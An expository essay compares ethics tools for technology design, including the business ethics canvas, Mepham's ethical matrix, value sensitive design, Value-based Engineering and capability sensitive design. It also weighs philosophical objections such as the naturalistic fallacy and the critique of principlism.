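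Every tool has to simplify, since a canvas with room for every view of what exists would be blank. Mushkani accepts this and considers simplifying legitimate if the designers limit its scope, explain their choices and keep a record of dissent, and if the people affected can challenge the categories as well as the results. The evidence for this remedy is thin so far, consisting of 11 expert interviews and three related urban projects, and Mushkani presents the resulting framework as preliminary. The remedy also has a drawback, because if each community can rewrite the headings on the form, two benefits offices that buy the same software may no longer be answering the same questions.

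## How tools present several moral views in plain language

Most AI ethics tools have fixed headings, so all teams using the same tool answer the same questions. But the designers have already settled some philosophical matters for them, such as which moral views to include and who counts as a stakeholder. The designers must also summarize each moral theory in a sentence or two, and the summary does not always mean the same as the theory.

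### Lenses on a canvas

Vidgen and colleagues developed the business ethics canvas at a travel company, which they give the pseudonym EuroTravel. They tried the canvas on DaysOut, a feature EuroTravel was already developing to recommend day trips to individual customers. Nobody had examined its ethics systematically. The company rejected many other ideas out of hand as unethical, but DaysOut looked harmless, so it was a useful test of whether the canvas could reveal anything unexpected.

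The team began with an ordinary business planning sheet, where they described the customers' problem, the proposed solution and the expected benefits. They copied the solution and the customers into the middle of the ethics canvas, then added everyone else who could affect DaysOut or be affected by it. If nobody from a stakeholder group could attend, someone in the workshop would represent that group.

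Then they worked clockwise through the five moral boxes. Under utility, they considered who would gain from DaysOut and who would be harmed. Under rights, they considered which rights, such as privacy, the feature might respect or infringe, and under justice, whether its results would be fair. Under the common good, they asked which communities were involved and what would be good for each as a whole. Last, under virtue, they asked how DaysOut would shape the character of the company and the people in it.

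Participants wrote their answers on sticky notes, using green for opportunities, red or pink for risks and yellow for neutral points. Each opportunity or risk had to start with a verb ending in "-ing", so that people described an actual change. A vague worry about tourism might become "crowding a small village every Sunday". Everyone then voted by putting a few dots on the notes they thought most important. The group discussed the notes in order of votes, so a serious risk with few dots might have to wait. If the group could not responsibly reduce a serious enough risk, they were to put the idea aside. Otherwise they revised the business plan and went back and forth between the two sheets until the design was both profitable and ethically acceptable.

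The main result was that EuroTravel noticed the owners of the attractions. The product owner said the team had not really considered them before, although DaysOut would send them customers. EuroTravel contacted the owners, offered to promote the attractions jointly and arranged for them to report problems such as congestion. According to the product owner, the campaign also made a meaningful difference to profits.

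The evidence for this is an interview that the academics on the team held with the lead practitioner, with no similar project for comparison. It is also weak evidence that the five moral boxes helped, because the attraction owners were identified as stakeholders, and Vidgen and colleagues had added the stakeholder box to the Markkula Center's scheme. The moral questions may have helped, since the risks on the canvas gave EuroTravel a reason to work with the owners and not just send them crowds. But a simple list of everyone affected might have had much the same effect. And because the change was good for business, the case does not show what a team would do if the canvas revealed a costly problem.

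When the paper appeared, EuroTravel had not yet made the canvas part of its normal work. Using it on every project would have taken too much time, and nobody had a clear rule for choosing projects. Some of the right people, such as residents of a popular destination, were hard to reach. Users need no philosophical training, but they do need imagination and the courage to speak openly in front of colleagues, who may be their managers. They also need managers who tolerate criticism, because raising an ethical problem can put an employee's career at risk. Anyone responsible for an earlier project may become defensive if the canvas makes that project look unethical.

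The canvas mainly accommodates several moral theories. It can also include the views of several stakeholders, but only if they come to the workshop, because a data scientist playing the role of a villager can only guess what villagers think.

Adapting the theories for the canvas changed some of them. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that a team could approach the virtue box by imagining the plan in tomorrow's newspapers and considering whether the story would help or damage the brand. A product manager can answer that quickly, but the answer is about reputation rather than virtue. A callous plan could pass this test if it hurt people whom newspaper readers did not care about.

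The Markkula Center's wording has a similar problem. In the current framework, users applying the utilitarian lens look for the option that does the most good and least harm "for as many stakeholders as possible". Suppose one version of DaysOut would give 900 travellers a slightly nicer trip, and another would spare 100 villagers from traffic jams every weekend. A utilitarian would choose whichever did more good in total, which might well be the one that helped the villagers. A reader of the Center's question could easily think they should choose the version that helps more people.

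The canvas has no box for care ethics, the newest of the six lenses of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Care ethics starts from relationships and from listening to particular people in their own circumstances. For DaysOut, that could mean talking to the owner of the village café before estimating the benefit to an average resident. The Center now puts rights and justice first, while the canvas still starts with utility. Vidgen and colleagues chose their order by trying various layouts until one "felt right", and it matched the order in the Center's app at the time.

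The order of the lenses could influence the answers. A team that has just listed the benefits of a plan may treat a right as one more drawback to weigh against them, whereas a team that starts with rights may rule out some plans before considering their benefits. Kwan and colleagues try to limit such effects by telling users to apply every lens rather than choose among them. They also acknowledge that the lenses do not cover the full range of history and cultures, because the Center kept to common themes that people could apply easily. Care ethics adds another theory, but it too comes mainly from Western philosophy.

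### Stakeholders against principles

Ben Mepham, a British bioethicist, introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people judge new technologies in food and farming. It is a table with stakeholders down the side and moral principles along the top. Mepham's *Role of food ethics in food policy* applies it to consumers, producers, the organisms that farmers treat, and the surrounding plants and animals.

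The principles come from medicine. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave doctors and nurses four mid-level principles, which sit between a general theory and a particular case: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Schroeder and Palmer explain that Mepham kept autonomy and justice but replaced doing good and avoiding harm with wellbeing. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about why a patient's choices matter, but both can usually agree that they do, so a hospital can use the autonomy principle without settling the argument.

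In *Ethical Matrix Manual*, Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006) use the example of bovine somatotrophin, a hormone that farmers can give cows to make them produce more milk. Each cell in the matrix describes what respecting one principle would mean for one group.

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Satisfactory income and working conditions | Freedom to manage the farm | Fair trade laws and practices |
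| Consumers | Safe, acceptable food and quality of life | Democratic, informed choice | Affordable food |
| Dairy cows | Animal welfare | Freedom of behaviour | Intrinsic value |
| Wild plants and animals | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

A group using the table compares the present situation with what they expect if farmers adopt the hormone. They collect evidence for each cell and discuss how far they trust it, since a manufacturer may have paid for the research. Many groups then give each cell a score, often from −2 to +2. For a genetically modified crop, for example, farmers' profits might get +1 and biodiversity −1. Finally, the members weigh the effects against each other to reach a judgement. Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores a "serious misuse", because a point in one cell may matter much more than a point in another.

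Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about the hormone. One may think cheaper milk is worth some suffering, while the other thinks harming cows is much worse than failing to help shoppers. The matrix does not settle this, but it lets them see that they disagree about how much the cows matter rather than about the facts.

The wellbeing column represents utilitarianism, the autonomy column represents deontology, and the fairness column represents John Rawls's theory of justice. Virtue ethics has no column, because Mepham and colleagues set out to cover consequentialism and deontology, which they regard as the two major traditions in Western ethics. A group could therefore complete the table without considering the character of a farmer who would use the hormone.

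The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) defends using principles on the grounds that hardly anyone lives as a strict utilitarian or Kantian. Most people mix the theories with intuition and what their culture has taught them, and few would reject wellbeing, autonomy or justice altogether. That is a good reason to start with these three principles, though people easily agree on such general words. The guide sums up Kant's view as the Golden Rule, "Do as you would be done by". Kant thought a version of that rule was too weak to be the basis of morality, and pointed out that a criminal could use it to argue against being punished. The slogan is probably close enough for a farmer or shopper in a workshop, but someone who relied on it would not be reasoning as Kant did.

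The rows involve a philosophical choice too. On the business ethics canvas, stakeholders are people and organisations with some connection to the project, but the groups in the matrix's rows must have "ethical standing", meaning they matter for their own sake. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethics A toolkit for food businesses* (2010) therefore suggests treating a farm animal, or even an ecosystem, as a stakeholder.

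A matrix partly answers the objection that a typical canvas treats land only as something people have opinions about, because the land could have its own row. But somebody would have to speak for it, and the columns fit human beings best. In the table above, respecting the "autonomy" of wild plants and animals means protecting biodiversity, which is reasonable to care about but not much like making one's own choices.

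Organisers can fill in the cells of the matrix themselves or leave much of the work to the participants. If the organisers do it, the discussion stays focused and is more likely to finish, but they may push it towards their own views. If the participants do it, they can raise concerns that the organisers missed, but this takes longer, and people who misunderstand the method may use it to support a position they already hold. The matrix for the Norwegian fishing industry changed a good deal after its organisers talked to fishermen, consumers and others. The final version covered seven groups, including future generations, and replaced autonomy with dignity. It provides for several stakeholders as well as several moral theories, and could accommodate a different tradition if the participants came from one.

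Mepham designed the matrix for people with little or no training in ethical theory. Yet Mepham and colleagues recommend that a small group get professional advice on ethical theory when choosing the rows and writing the cells, and that it have scientific experts to question. They also warn that the matrix is of real value only to users who engage with the issues "at a theoretical level". So beginners can take part in a discussion using the matrix, but may need a specialist to set it up.

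AI developers have adapted the idea. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) describes a matrix for a French music-streaming service that wanted to help listeners discover independent artists. The rows are listeners, artists, the service and independent record labels, and the columns are culture, equity, diversity, trust and usefulness. For artists, equity means having the same chance of being recommended however popular they are, and usefulness means earning enough to live on. The matrix lists diversity as not concerning the labels, since a label often specialises in one kind of music.

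These columns let the matrix cover several values instead of several theories. Muhlenbach calls choosing the values one of the hardest parts of the method and suggests starting from a published list, such as the ten principles of the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, then adding or replacing values to suit the product.

To make diversity something a computer could calculate, the developers then measured how different two pieces of music were, partly through an experiment with listeners, and used a curve to turn this difference, *d*, into a score. The curve is an upside-down "Mexican hat", which in its usual form is proportional to −(1 − *d*²/*s*²)e^(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *s* sets the width. The score is lowest for music identical to what the listener already likes, rises to a peak at about 1.7 times *s*, and then falls back towards zero. A fan of trip hop would therefore get dub or acid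 house, but not more trip hop or a symphony. If listeners complain, the system can move the peak closer to their usual taste.

The developers decide how much unfamiliar music is enough, and listeners can then adjust it. Muhlenbach presents this as a way to respect values that seem to conflict, but it is more of a compromise. Muhlenbach also does not describe any workshop where artists or labels filled in their own rows, so the table may contain only what the developers thought these groups wanted.

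### Principles turned into questions

Start-ups apply Digital Catapult's framework mostly by answering questions. In *Ethics as a service* (2021), Morley, Elhalal and colleagues divide the framework into four levels, from the most abstract to the most practical. The first level contains Floridi and Cowls's five principles. The second restates them as seven plainer instructions, so that non-maleficence becomes "know and manage your risks" and "use data responsibly". The third consists of questions for discussion, and the fourth of practical tools, such as software that checks data for bias.

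Suppose a start-up is developing the fraud software that the benefits office wants to buy. Its founders may agree that they should do no harm but not know how to put that into practice. Under "use data responsibly", they would have to say whether people can remove themselves from the dataset and from any model the company has trained on it. The founders may never have considered removing people from the model. If they deleted only the claimant's record, the model would still contain what it had learned from that record.

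Morley and colleagues base the third level on the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. Everyone must be able to take part as an equal, question any claim and say what they want, and nobody may use threats or rank to get their way. Participants should be persuaded by the better argument alone. This differs from a vote, and also from bargaining, in which people with more power can usually get more of what they want.

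In practice, the discussions at Digital Catapult are much smaller. Two members of an advisory group lead a consultation with each start-up that joins its support programme. The group's members have included philosophers of science, a legal scholar and an engineer. They do not pass or fail the start-ups. Over 35 companies had taken part when Digital Catapult published *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020). But benefit claimants and factory workers do not take part in these consultations, so agreement between the founders and two advisers cannot show that the people affected would accept the result.

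The experts can still notice things that the founders miss. When a manager at one manufacturing site added employees to an AI product, the product sent them a notification and a consent request. The consultations showed that some workers may not feel able to refuse an employer, even though requesting consent appears to respect their autonomy. Many companies also thought they had dealt with responsible data use once they complied with data protection law, or that the topic did not apply to them because they held no personal data. The experts had to keep bringing them back to the topic, which a start-up with only the written questions might have marked as complete without further thought.

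These examples come from Digital Catapult, which employed several of the people behind *Ethics as a service* and had an interest in the framework's success. Still, they suggest that the framework is accessible partly because the company can rely on someone else's training. The founders mainly need to know their product and be willing to talk about it honestly.

Digital Catapult states that the framework does not impose value judgements, assume any objective truth or dictate universal concepts. It accepts some relativism, since the answers depend on each person's own values. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. "Promote diversity, equality and inclusion" is a value judgement, however widely people share it, and start-ups must already comply with the law and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Habermas was not a relativist either, since he held that a norm that passes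 his test is valid for everyone, including people who dislike it. It would be more accurate to say that Digital Catapult chose the values and left companies some freedom to interpret them. The framework includes several values, but several stakeholders take part only if the company involves them.

Morley and colleagues recognise that a company given too much freedom could interpret each principle to suit itself. They propose "ethics as a service", in which an independent board writes the ethical code with the people the company's products may affect, approves a list of tools and audits the company. The company decides what each principle means for its product, chooses tools from the list and publishes its reasons. That would be closer to Habermas, because affected people would have a real chance to influence the design. Digital Catapult was trying out part of the scheme in 2021, and Morley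 and colleagues said nobody yet knew whether it worked.

Some designers leave out principles and theories. *Ethics Toolkit*, by Travaglianti and Both, offers five worksheets from Stanford University for researchers and professionals in any field, whereas Hladikova and colleagues made their 2025 tool for software teams. On one sheet, users write the story of their project as if looking back from the future. On another, they start with an action and trace its effects on people, then the secondary effects, and finally the values that these effects promote or degrade. Cards explain values such as wellbeing and justice in everyday words.

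Users can fill in these sheets without having heard of Kant or utilitarianism. But most of the sheets divide the page into benefits and harms, which suits consequentialist thinking. Someone who believes the bank's chatbot should not deceive customers, even if the deception harms nobody, could record this objection only as a "harm" or as damage to a value. The toolkit by Travaglianti and Both also has space for the fairness of the results. Still, the sheets make some moral views easier to express than others, and users who never see the theories' names may find this harder to notice.

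### Asking stakeholders what they value

Designers can also talk to stakeholders first and write the headings afterwards. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed this approach, value sensitive design, in the late 1980s and 1990s. Designers start with a value, a technology or a setting, then identify the people who will use the system and those it will affect indirectly. With the fraud software, the investigators are direct stakeholders, while the claimants, who have the most to lose, are indirect stakeholders because they never use it.

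The designers list the benefits and harms for each group, match them to values, and look for conflicts. This involves three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they might clarify what privacy means for someone who has to share bank statements to claim a benefit. In an empirical one, they could interview claimants and watch investigators at work. In a technical one, they would look at which features protect privacy and which weaken it, such as a screen that shows the whole file when the investigator needs only one page.

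Value sensitive design aims mainly to include several stakeholders, who bring different values. It does not commit designers to any moral theory, which some critics consider a weakness. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, argue that without a theory, many people just list benefits and harms, and so become utilitarians without meaning to. Their method, Value-based Engineering, adds questions from other theories and a detailed procedure for turning the answers into technical requirements. It developed alongside IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that IEEE published in 2021. Spiekermann helped start the standard project, wrote the early drafts and served as vice-chair of the working group.

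The method starts with three questions for representatives of the stakeholders, which in plain words are:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have for everyone it affects? (utilitarianism)
- What could it do to people's character if many people used it? (virtue ethics)
- Which of these values matter so much to you that you would want a universal law to protect them? (duty ethics, a form of deontology)

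A fourth question should come from a philosophical tradition of the region where the company will use the system. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that the other three, about consequences, character and duty, come from the Western canon. But they argue that most cultures have some idea of good character, such as the *junzi*, or exemplary person, in Confucian ethics, and that every culture has duties. This makes the questions easier to use around the world, but people still have to fit their morality into those three categories, so the fourth question is important if the method is to provide for several traditions.

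Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method with a start-up that planned to offer video calls with a doctor. After a first diagnosis, the doctor would refer the patient to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly. The team named 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, old people without internet access, and young doctors who did not yet have a reputation.

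The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, but the question about character produced the most original ones. For example, doctors who rated each other might become competitive and dishonest, and patients might lie to get a quick referral.

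These numbers are less impressive than they look, because they compare a brainstorm with a business plan, which is only a summary. Spiekermann and Winkler also don't compare their questions with an open request to list everything that might go wrong, so the extra ideas could have come from having more people and more time. The originality of the answers about character is better evidence that the theories helped, since few people just listing benefits and harms would have thought about how the ratings might affect doctors. The team used only the three Western questions, so the case provides no evidence about the fourth.

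The wording of the duty question also changes the theory. Kant's test is whether everyone could follow the rule behind an action. Someone who breaks a promise to get out of trouble could not want everyone to do the same, because promises would then be worthless. In the engineering version, people pick the values they care about most, so a doctor who feels strongly about efficiency could name it without applying Kant's test.

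People need no philosophical training to answer the questions, though they do have to name the values behind their worries. Making sense of the answers is much harder, and Spiekermann and Winkler give this job to a "value expert", who should know both the technology and a branch of philosophy called material value-ethics. When somebody worried that patients might lie in a video call because nobody held them accountable, the expert had to recognise that honesty was at stake as well as accountability. Sorting the 467 effects took several days and produced 14 groups, each around one core value. The expert may choose the core values by counting how often people mention them, but should also trust their own judgement about what matters, and then check the result with the stakeholders.

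The company's leaders then rank the groups of values with the stakeholders' consent, and abandon the product if it would do too much damage. Engineers turn each value into more specific qualities and then into requirements, which they number so that anyone can trace a feature back to the reason for it. At the start-up, the value of equality led to a more specific quality, avoiding bias against uninsured patients. One possible technical measure was to keep a patient's insurance status off the doctor's screen. Other requirements did not involve software, because poor patients would gain little from a list of excellent specialists if those specialists refused to treat them.

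The procedure rests on a strong philosophical claim, which Spiekermann and Winkler take from the German philosopher Max Scheler. Scheler held that values exist whether or not anyone recognises them, much like the truths of geometry, and that people become aware of them through feeling. He also held that values have a natural order, in which higher ones last longer, go deeper and are worth more in themselves. Respect between doctors is therefore higher than efficiency, which is only good as a means to something else. Digital Catapult says its framework assumes no objective truth, while Value-based Engineering assumes objective values, yet a user of either might just see a list of sensible questions. A value pluralist like Isaiah Berlin could accept that there are many values, but not that they have an order that settles their conflicts in advance.

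The order of values does not always settle conflicts between them. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the start-up to put knowledge first and build a secure network where doctors could help each other with difficult diagnoses. The chief executive preferred equality, which meant a simple service that would refer any patient to a good specialist and store as little data as possible. Both values seem worth having for their own sake, and both were among the 14 core values drawn from the stakeholders' answers. The start-up went with equality because the chief executive chose it.

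## Whether plural values can guide decisions without a moral theory

A different chief executive of the video-doctor start-up could have ranked knowledge above equality and followed Value-based Engineering just as faithfully. Value sensitive design, the older method, leaves even more for designers to decide because it doesn't commit them to any theory of right and wrong. Its critics argue that designers can use it to collect any number of values and still not know which ones ought to count.

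The founders of value sensitive design deliberately left out a moral theory. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) trace this decision to Batya Friedman and David Hendry's view that moral debate is "rife with disagreement" anyway. Friedman and colleagues offer designers a starting list of 13 values, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness. Friedman and Hendry accept that the list is incomplete and has roots in both deontology and consequentialism.

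### From what people value to what is valuable

The best-known criticism comes from the Dutch philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, in a 2011 article that is also a chapter of the thesis *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Huits, 2010). Its main point goes back to David Hume, who observed in the 18th century that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. That is why the bank could not settle the matter of the undeclared chatbot by surveying its customers. To conclude from a survey that a product ought to be convenient, designers need a further premise, perhaps that they should give people what they value, and that is a moral claim somebody has to defend.

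Manders-Huits calls this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it for a slightly different error, defining "good" in terms of natural facts.) Friedman and colleagues acknowledged that facts do not entail values, but in the same passage they wrote that values depend on "the interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu". Manders-Huits objects that this is a sociologist's idea of a value, which covers what people find important but not what they should find important.

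The survey answers may also be hard to interpret. In one of Manders-Huits's examples, an online system advises patients with an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Patients fill in a questionnaire but cannot see how the system reaches its advice. If many say they fear for their autonomy, some may have misunderstood the system, and others may mean different things by "autonomy". They may also change their minds after using the system. In a real study of web users, 67 per cent worried about security and 49 per cent about privacy, but the researchers had not defined these terms precisely, so a designer could make little use of the difference.

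Even perfect answers would not tell designers how to trade one value against another, or whether the majority or the designers should decide. Friedman's team worked on UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, and let people choose the indicators that reflected their own values. Manders-Huits likes the idea but points out that it gives planners no way to tell a moral value from a wish or a whim.

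Designers of AI systems have mostly not filled this gap. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI and found that researchers rarely used an explicit method to resolve tensions between values. In the one exception they describe, researchers ranked the values by participants' ratings, which again measure what people prefer.

### When most people want something unjust

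The objection is easiest to judge in a case where the majority is clearly wrong. Suppose a housing association with 400 tenants wants software to rank applicants for its flats. It surveys the tenants, and 320 of them want priority for people who have relatives on the estate. They call the value behind this "community". Nearly all the tenants belong to one ethnic group, so the rule would keep almost everyone else out, and some tenants want it for that reason.

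The survey accurately records what the tenants value. But as Van de Poel (2024) points out in *Design for values*, some people think it important to treat those of another race, gender or age differently, and that does not make discrimination morally valuable.

A defender of value sensitive design could reply that the applicants are stakeholders too, and would object. That is true, but if the association just goes with the larger group, the outcome depends on whether applicants outnumber tenants, which has nothing to do with whether the rule is fair. The defender could also point out that freedom from bias is one of the 13 values. But so is identity, which the tenants could claim for their side, and the list doesn't rank one value above another.

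A third reply uses a technique called value dams and flows, which Kozlovski (2022) describes in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*. A flow is a feature that a large share of stakeholders want because of their values, and a dam is one that even a small group strongly opposes. Designers try to remove dams. This would protect the applicants, because a feature they strongly opposed would count as a dam. But it would work just as well for 30 tenants who were furious at the thought of outsiders moving in, because the technique depends on how strongly people object, not on whether they have a good reason.

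So the objection succeeds against any tool that accepts stakeholders' values without assessing them. But it proves less than Manders-Huits thinks, because Hume's point shows only that a decision needs a moral premise as well as facts about opinion, not that it needs a whole moral theory. To reject the tenants' rule, the association needs a premise such as that a landlord may not shut people out because of their ethnicity. Consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all defend that premise. The staff can be sure of it without knowing which of the three is right, and can be more confident in it than in any theory.

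Van de Poel concludes more modestly that designers should examine whether there are good reasons for the values stakeholders express, if possible in a shared moral discussion, and stay open to values nobody has mentioned. Bargaining would be a poor substitute, because a compromise may neglect marginalised people and future generations.

### Adopting a mid-level theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, propose using a mid-level moral theory, usually a small set of principles for one field of work. They think principles like "maximise utility" are too abstract to guide a design team. They set three requirements for the theory. It should explain what morality is for and how its principles relate to rights and duties. It should supply grounds for moral claims, including claims about which value comes first. And it should be simple enough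 for design teams, who cannot be expected to know much moral philosophy.

One advantage of naming a moral theory at the start is that everyone can see whose morality the team is using. Critics had complained that researchers who use value sensitive design sound more impartial than they are.

Jacobs and Huldtgren also hope that the choice of theory will cause little trouble. They quote the philosopher James Sterba, who holds that the most defensible versions of the traditional theories no longer differ in what they require in practice. This is too optimistic, because a consequentialist and a deontologist could easily disagree about the bank's chatbot, for example. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave designers free to choose among several mid-level theories, which is risky if their company is inclined to ethics shopping.

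*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) adopts a moral theory, the capability approach of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, rather than something they have a right to on paper. Nussbaum lists ten that every human being is entitled to, including bodily health, practical reason, play, respectful relations with others and control over one's surroundings. In her view, justice requires that everyone reach at least a threshold level of each.

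Jacobs gives the example of a town hall with two steps and a raised doorsill. People in wheelchairs cannot get in, so they fall below the threshold for control over their political surroundings. The design may therefore be unjust, even if most citizens like the steps. The housing association could reason in the same way. Nussbaum's list includes relations with others that are free of humiliation. Regardless of what 320 tenants would prefer, a rule that brands people as outsiders because of their ethnicity violates that requirement.

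Designers who use the method must also ask what each person needs in order to benefit. Jacobs applies it to an imaginary chatbot for people with depression or anxiety. Some users can't easily put their feelings into words, some live among people who regard mental illness as shameful, and some have no private place to type. A team that surveyed only its users' values might well overlook these differences. Designers then turn each capability into a norm and each norm into something engineers can build.

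| Capability | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with others | People can have confidential conversations | End-to-end encryption, so that only the user has access |
| Relations with others | People can talk about their feelings and be heard | Short daily messages that invite the user to talk |
| Health | Skilled professionals guide people with mental health problems | Professionals monitor what users write |

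The first and last requirements conflict, since nobody can monitor a conversation that only the user can read. Nussbaum holds that no capability may be traded for another, and that what to do when people cannot secure them all is "a purely practical question". Jacobs suggests looking for a design that meets both requirements, such as encryption with a red button for calling a human professional, or a test at the start that sends people with severe problems elsewhere. These ideas are sensible, but a person in crisis may not press the button, and the team would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of privacy. Jacobs acknowledges that conflicts between capabilities remain a challenge. The theory therefore answers the first of Manders-Huits's two main complaints, about what is valuable, but leaves much of the second, about trade-offs, unanswered.

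Kozlovski explains why this will keep happening. A theory with a single basic value, such as utilitarianism, can in principle rank every option, but one with several basic values cannot, so the conflicts it was supposed to settle recur within it. Kozlovski compares two nuclear reactors, one more secure and the other more sustainable. If neither is better overall and they are not equal either, they are "on a par", a relation that Ruth Chang proposed. Following Chang, Kozlovski thinks that reasons then cannot settle the choice, and that a community can rationally choose by committing itself to one option, for example because it wants to be a green community. This may well be a correct description of such choices, but the community is then deciding what it wants to be, and the theory cannot guide that decision.

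### Whether one theory gives up the pluralism

Critics have called Nussbaum's list paternalistic, because a philosopher wrote it and the people it applies to had no vote. Nussbaum replies that the list is deliberately abstract, so that citizens can work out the details, and that it is open to revision. Jacobs adds that designers should discuss the list with stakeholders and learn from them. But in the version Jacobs prefers, the philosopher keeps the final say, because a group's belief in something does not make it right. This is hard to avoid, since the list would be no use against the tenants if they could vote to remove its entry on respectful relations.

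Whether this gives up pluralism depends on the kind of diversity people care about. A team using the list works with one theory and no longer considers what rival theories imply. But it still has ten separate values, and stakeholders help decide what each means for the product. The list accommodates different cultural traditions as far as its abstract wording allows.

Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, would let the theory vary from project to project. Designers choose a community, find a political philosophy that suits it, draw a list of values from that philosophy and put them in words the community would use. They then proceed much as in capability sensitive design. The paper's example is Dependency-Sensitive Design, which draws on the philosopher Eva Kittay. She argued that John Rawls's list of basic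 goods, such as income and freedom of movement, neglected people who depend on others and those who look after them, and she added care as a further good. A designer of fraud software who started from Kittay's list would want to check whether the software treats missed interviews as a sign of fraud, because that would penalise claimants who missed one to care for a sick parent.

That is a gain, because few general lists would lead anyone to the question. Maocheia-Ricci and Law think this version would suit older or disabled people better than refugees, for whom designers would look for another philosophy. But matching the philosophy to the community brings back the problem that theory was meant to solve. A doctrine of ethnic solidarity might match the housing association's tenants very well, and designers would need a reason other than fit to refuse it. The short workshop paper sketches the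 method but does not try it out on a product.

Designers can also work from one tradition and leave the others to other people. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) documented seven designs in existing social media that fit Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. They interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who thought the designs generally embodied the intended principles. Conwill and colleagues hope that others will do the same with other traditions. The industry as a whole would then reflect plural values, though each product would still reflect one view. Such interviews can show that a design fits a principle, but not that the principle is right. Also, people who use a product because their friends do have not chosen the tradition behind it.

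### Principles without a theory behind them

Mid-level principles are a compromise because people can share them while keeping their own moral theories. The main example is the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress, which Mepham later adapted for food and farming. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, describes their approach as moving from practice to philosophy. They began with the urgent problems of doctors and researchers and looked for the smallest set of ideas that would let people make decisions while still disagreeing about theory. In their view, every major theory gets something right about morality, but none covers all of it.

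Suppose researchers want to enrol patients in a trial without telling them. A utilitarian may object that secret trials would destroy trust in medicine, and a Kantian may object that the researchers would be using patients as mere means, but both can cite patients' autonomy as a reason to reject the plan.

The principles hold *prima facie*, meaning that each binds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. People then specify them by spelling out who must do what, when and how. A benefits office might specify respect for autonomy as "tell claimants before using their records to score them", and avoiding harm as "never stop a payment because of a score alone". When two specified rules still conflict, people have to weigh them.

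K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made the sharpest attack on this approach in 1990, coining "principlism" as a critical name for it. They argued that a real principle summarises a theory, so someone unsure how to apply Mill's principle of utility can go back to utilitarianism. In their view, the four principles have no such theory behind them and are only chapter headings for things worth thinking about. In a phrase that Annoni quotes, "they provide a guide only when no guide is needed". Clouser and Gert thought that doctors, given bits of Mill, Kant and Rawls as in an anthology, might conclude that they could use whichever they liked.

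In their view, specifying the principles does not help. Hospitals can define "autonomy" differently, and two careful people can follow the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions, with no impartial way to choose between them. The method is therefore better at defending decisions people have already made than at guiding new ones.

Gert and Clouser developed an alternative with Charles Culver. It consists of moral rules against causing harm, such as "do not kill" and "do not lie", together with ideals that morality encourages but does not require. Anyone who wants to break a rule first describes the case in terms that every moral agent could understand, then considers what would happen if everyone knew that people were allowed to break the rule in such cases. Breaking the rule is strongly justified if everyone would favour allowing it, unjustified if nobody would, and controversial if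 people would disagree.

The second step is a good question to include in any ethics tool. Officials who want to mislead claimants about how the office scores them would have to imagine a public rule that lets every office do the same, and someone with no philosophical training can do that. But the theory is better for catching people who make an exception for themselves than for settling disputes between honest people. Many hard cases would end up as "controversial", and the four principles don't give answers in those cases either.

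The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* weakens the objection that principles need a theory to order them. It points out that philosophers have not agreed on a theory, so a hospital that waited for one would wait a very long time. Even people who share a theory disagree about its correct version, and most theories leave several policies open in a concrete decision. But the entry also notes that when rules such as "keep promises" and "rescue people in danger" conflict, people naturally look for a higher standard to decide between them, and those who never do so may treat similar cases differently without noticing.

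Clouser and Gert are right about a tool that only lists four principles by name, but much less convincing about a benefits office that has written down specific rules, given reasons for them and applied them to everyone. Annoni partly agrees with them that the principles lack a foundation, but argues that they overlooked the special duties of a doctor, which nobody can derive from a morality that applies equally to everyone. The four principles came out of medical practice and may express those duties better.

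That defence may not extend to AI, which has no comparable practice to draw on. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers generally work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine also has a long professional history with its own norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and ways to hold people to account, such as taking away a doctor's licence. Without these, two companies can sign the same principle of fairness and do completely different things.

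Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that principles are mainly valuable for influencing the culture of the field, so that people who build AI come to expect certain questions and take them seriously. Seger agrees that principles run into the familiar difficulties when used as a starting point for detailed rules. This is a plausible defence of publishing principles, but it does little to help an official who has to approve or reject the fraud software this week.

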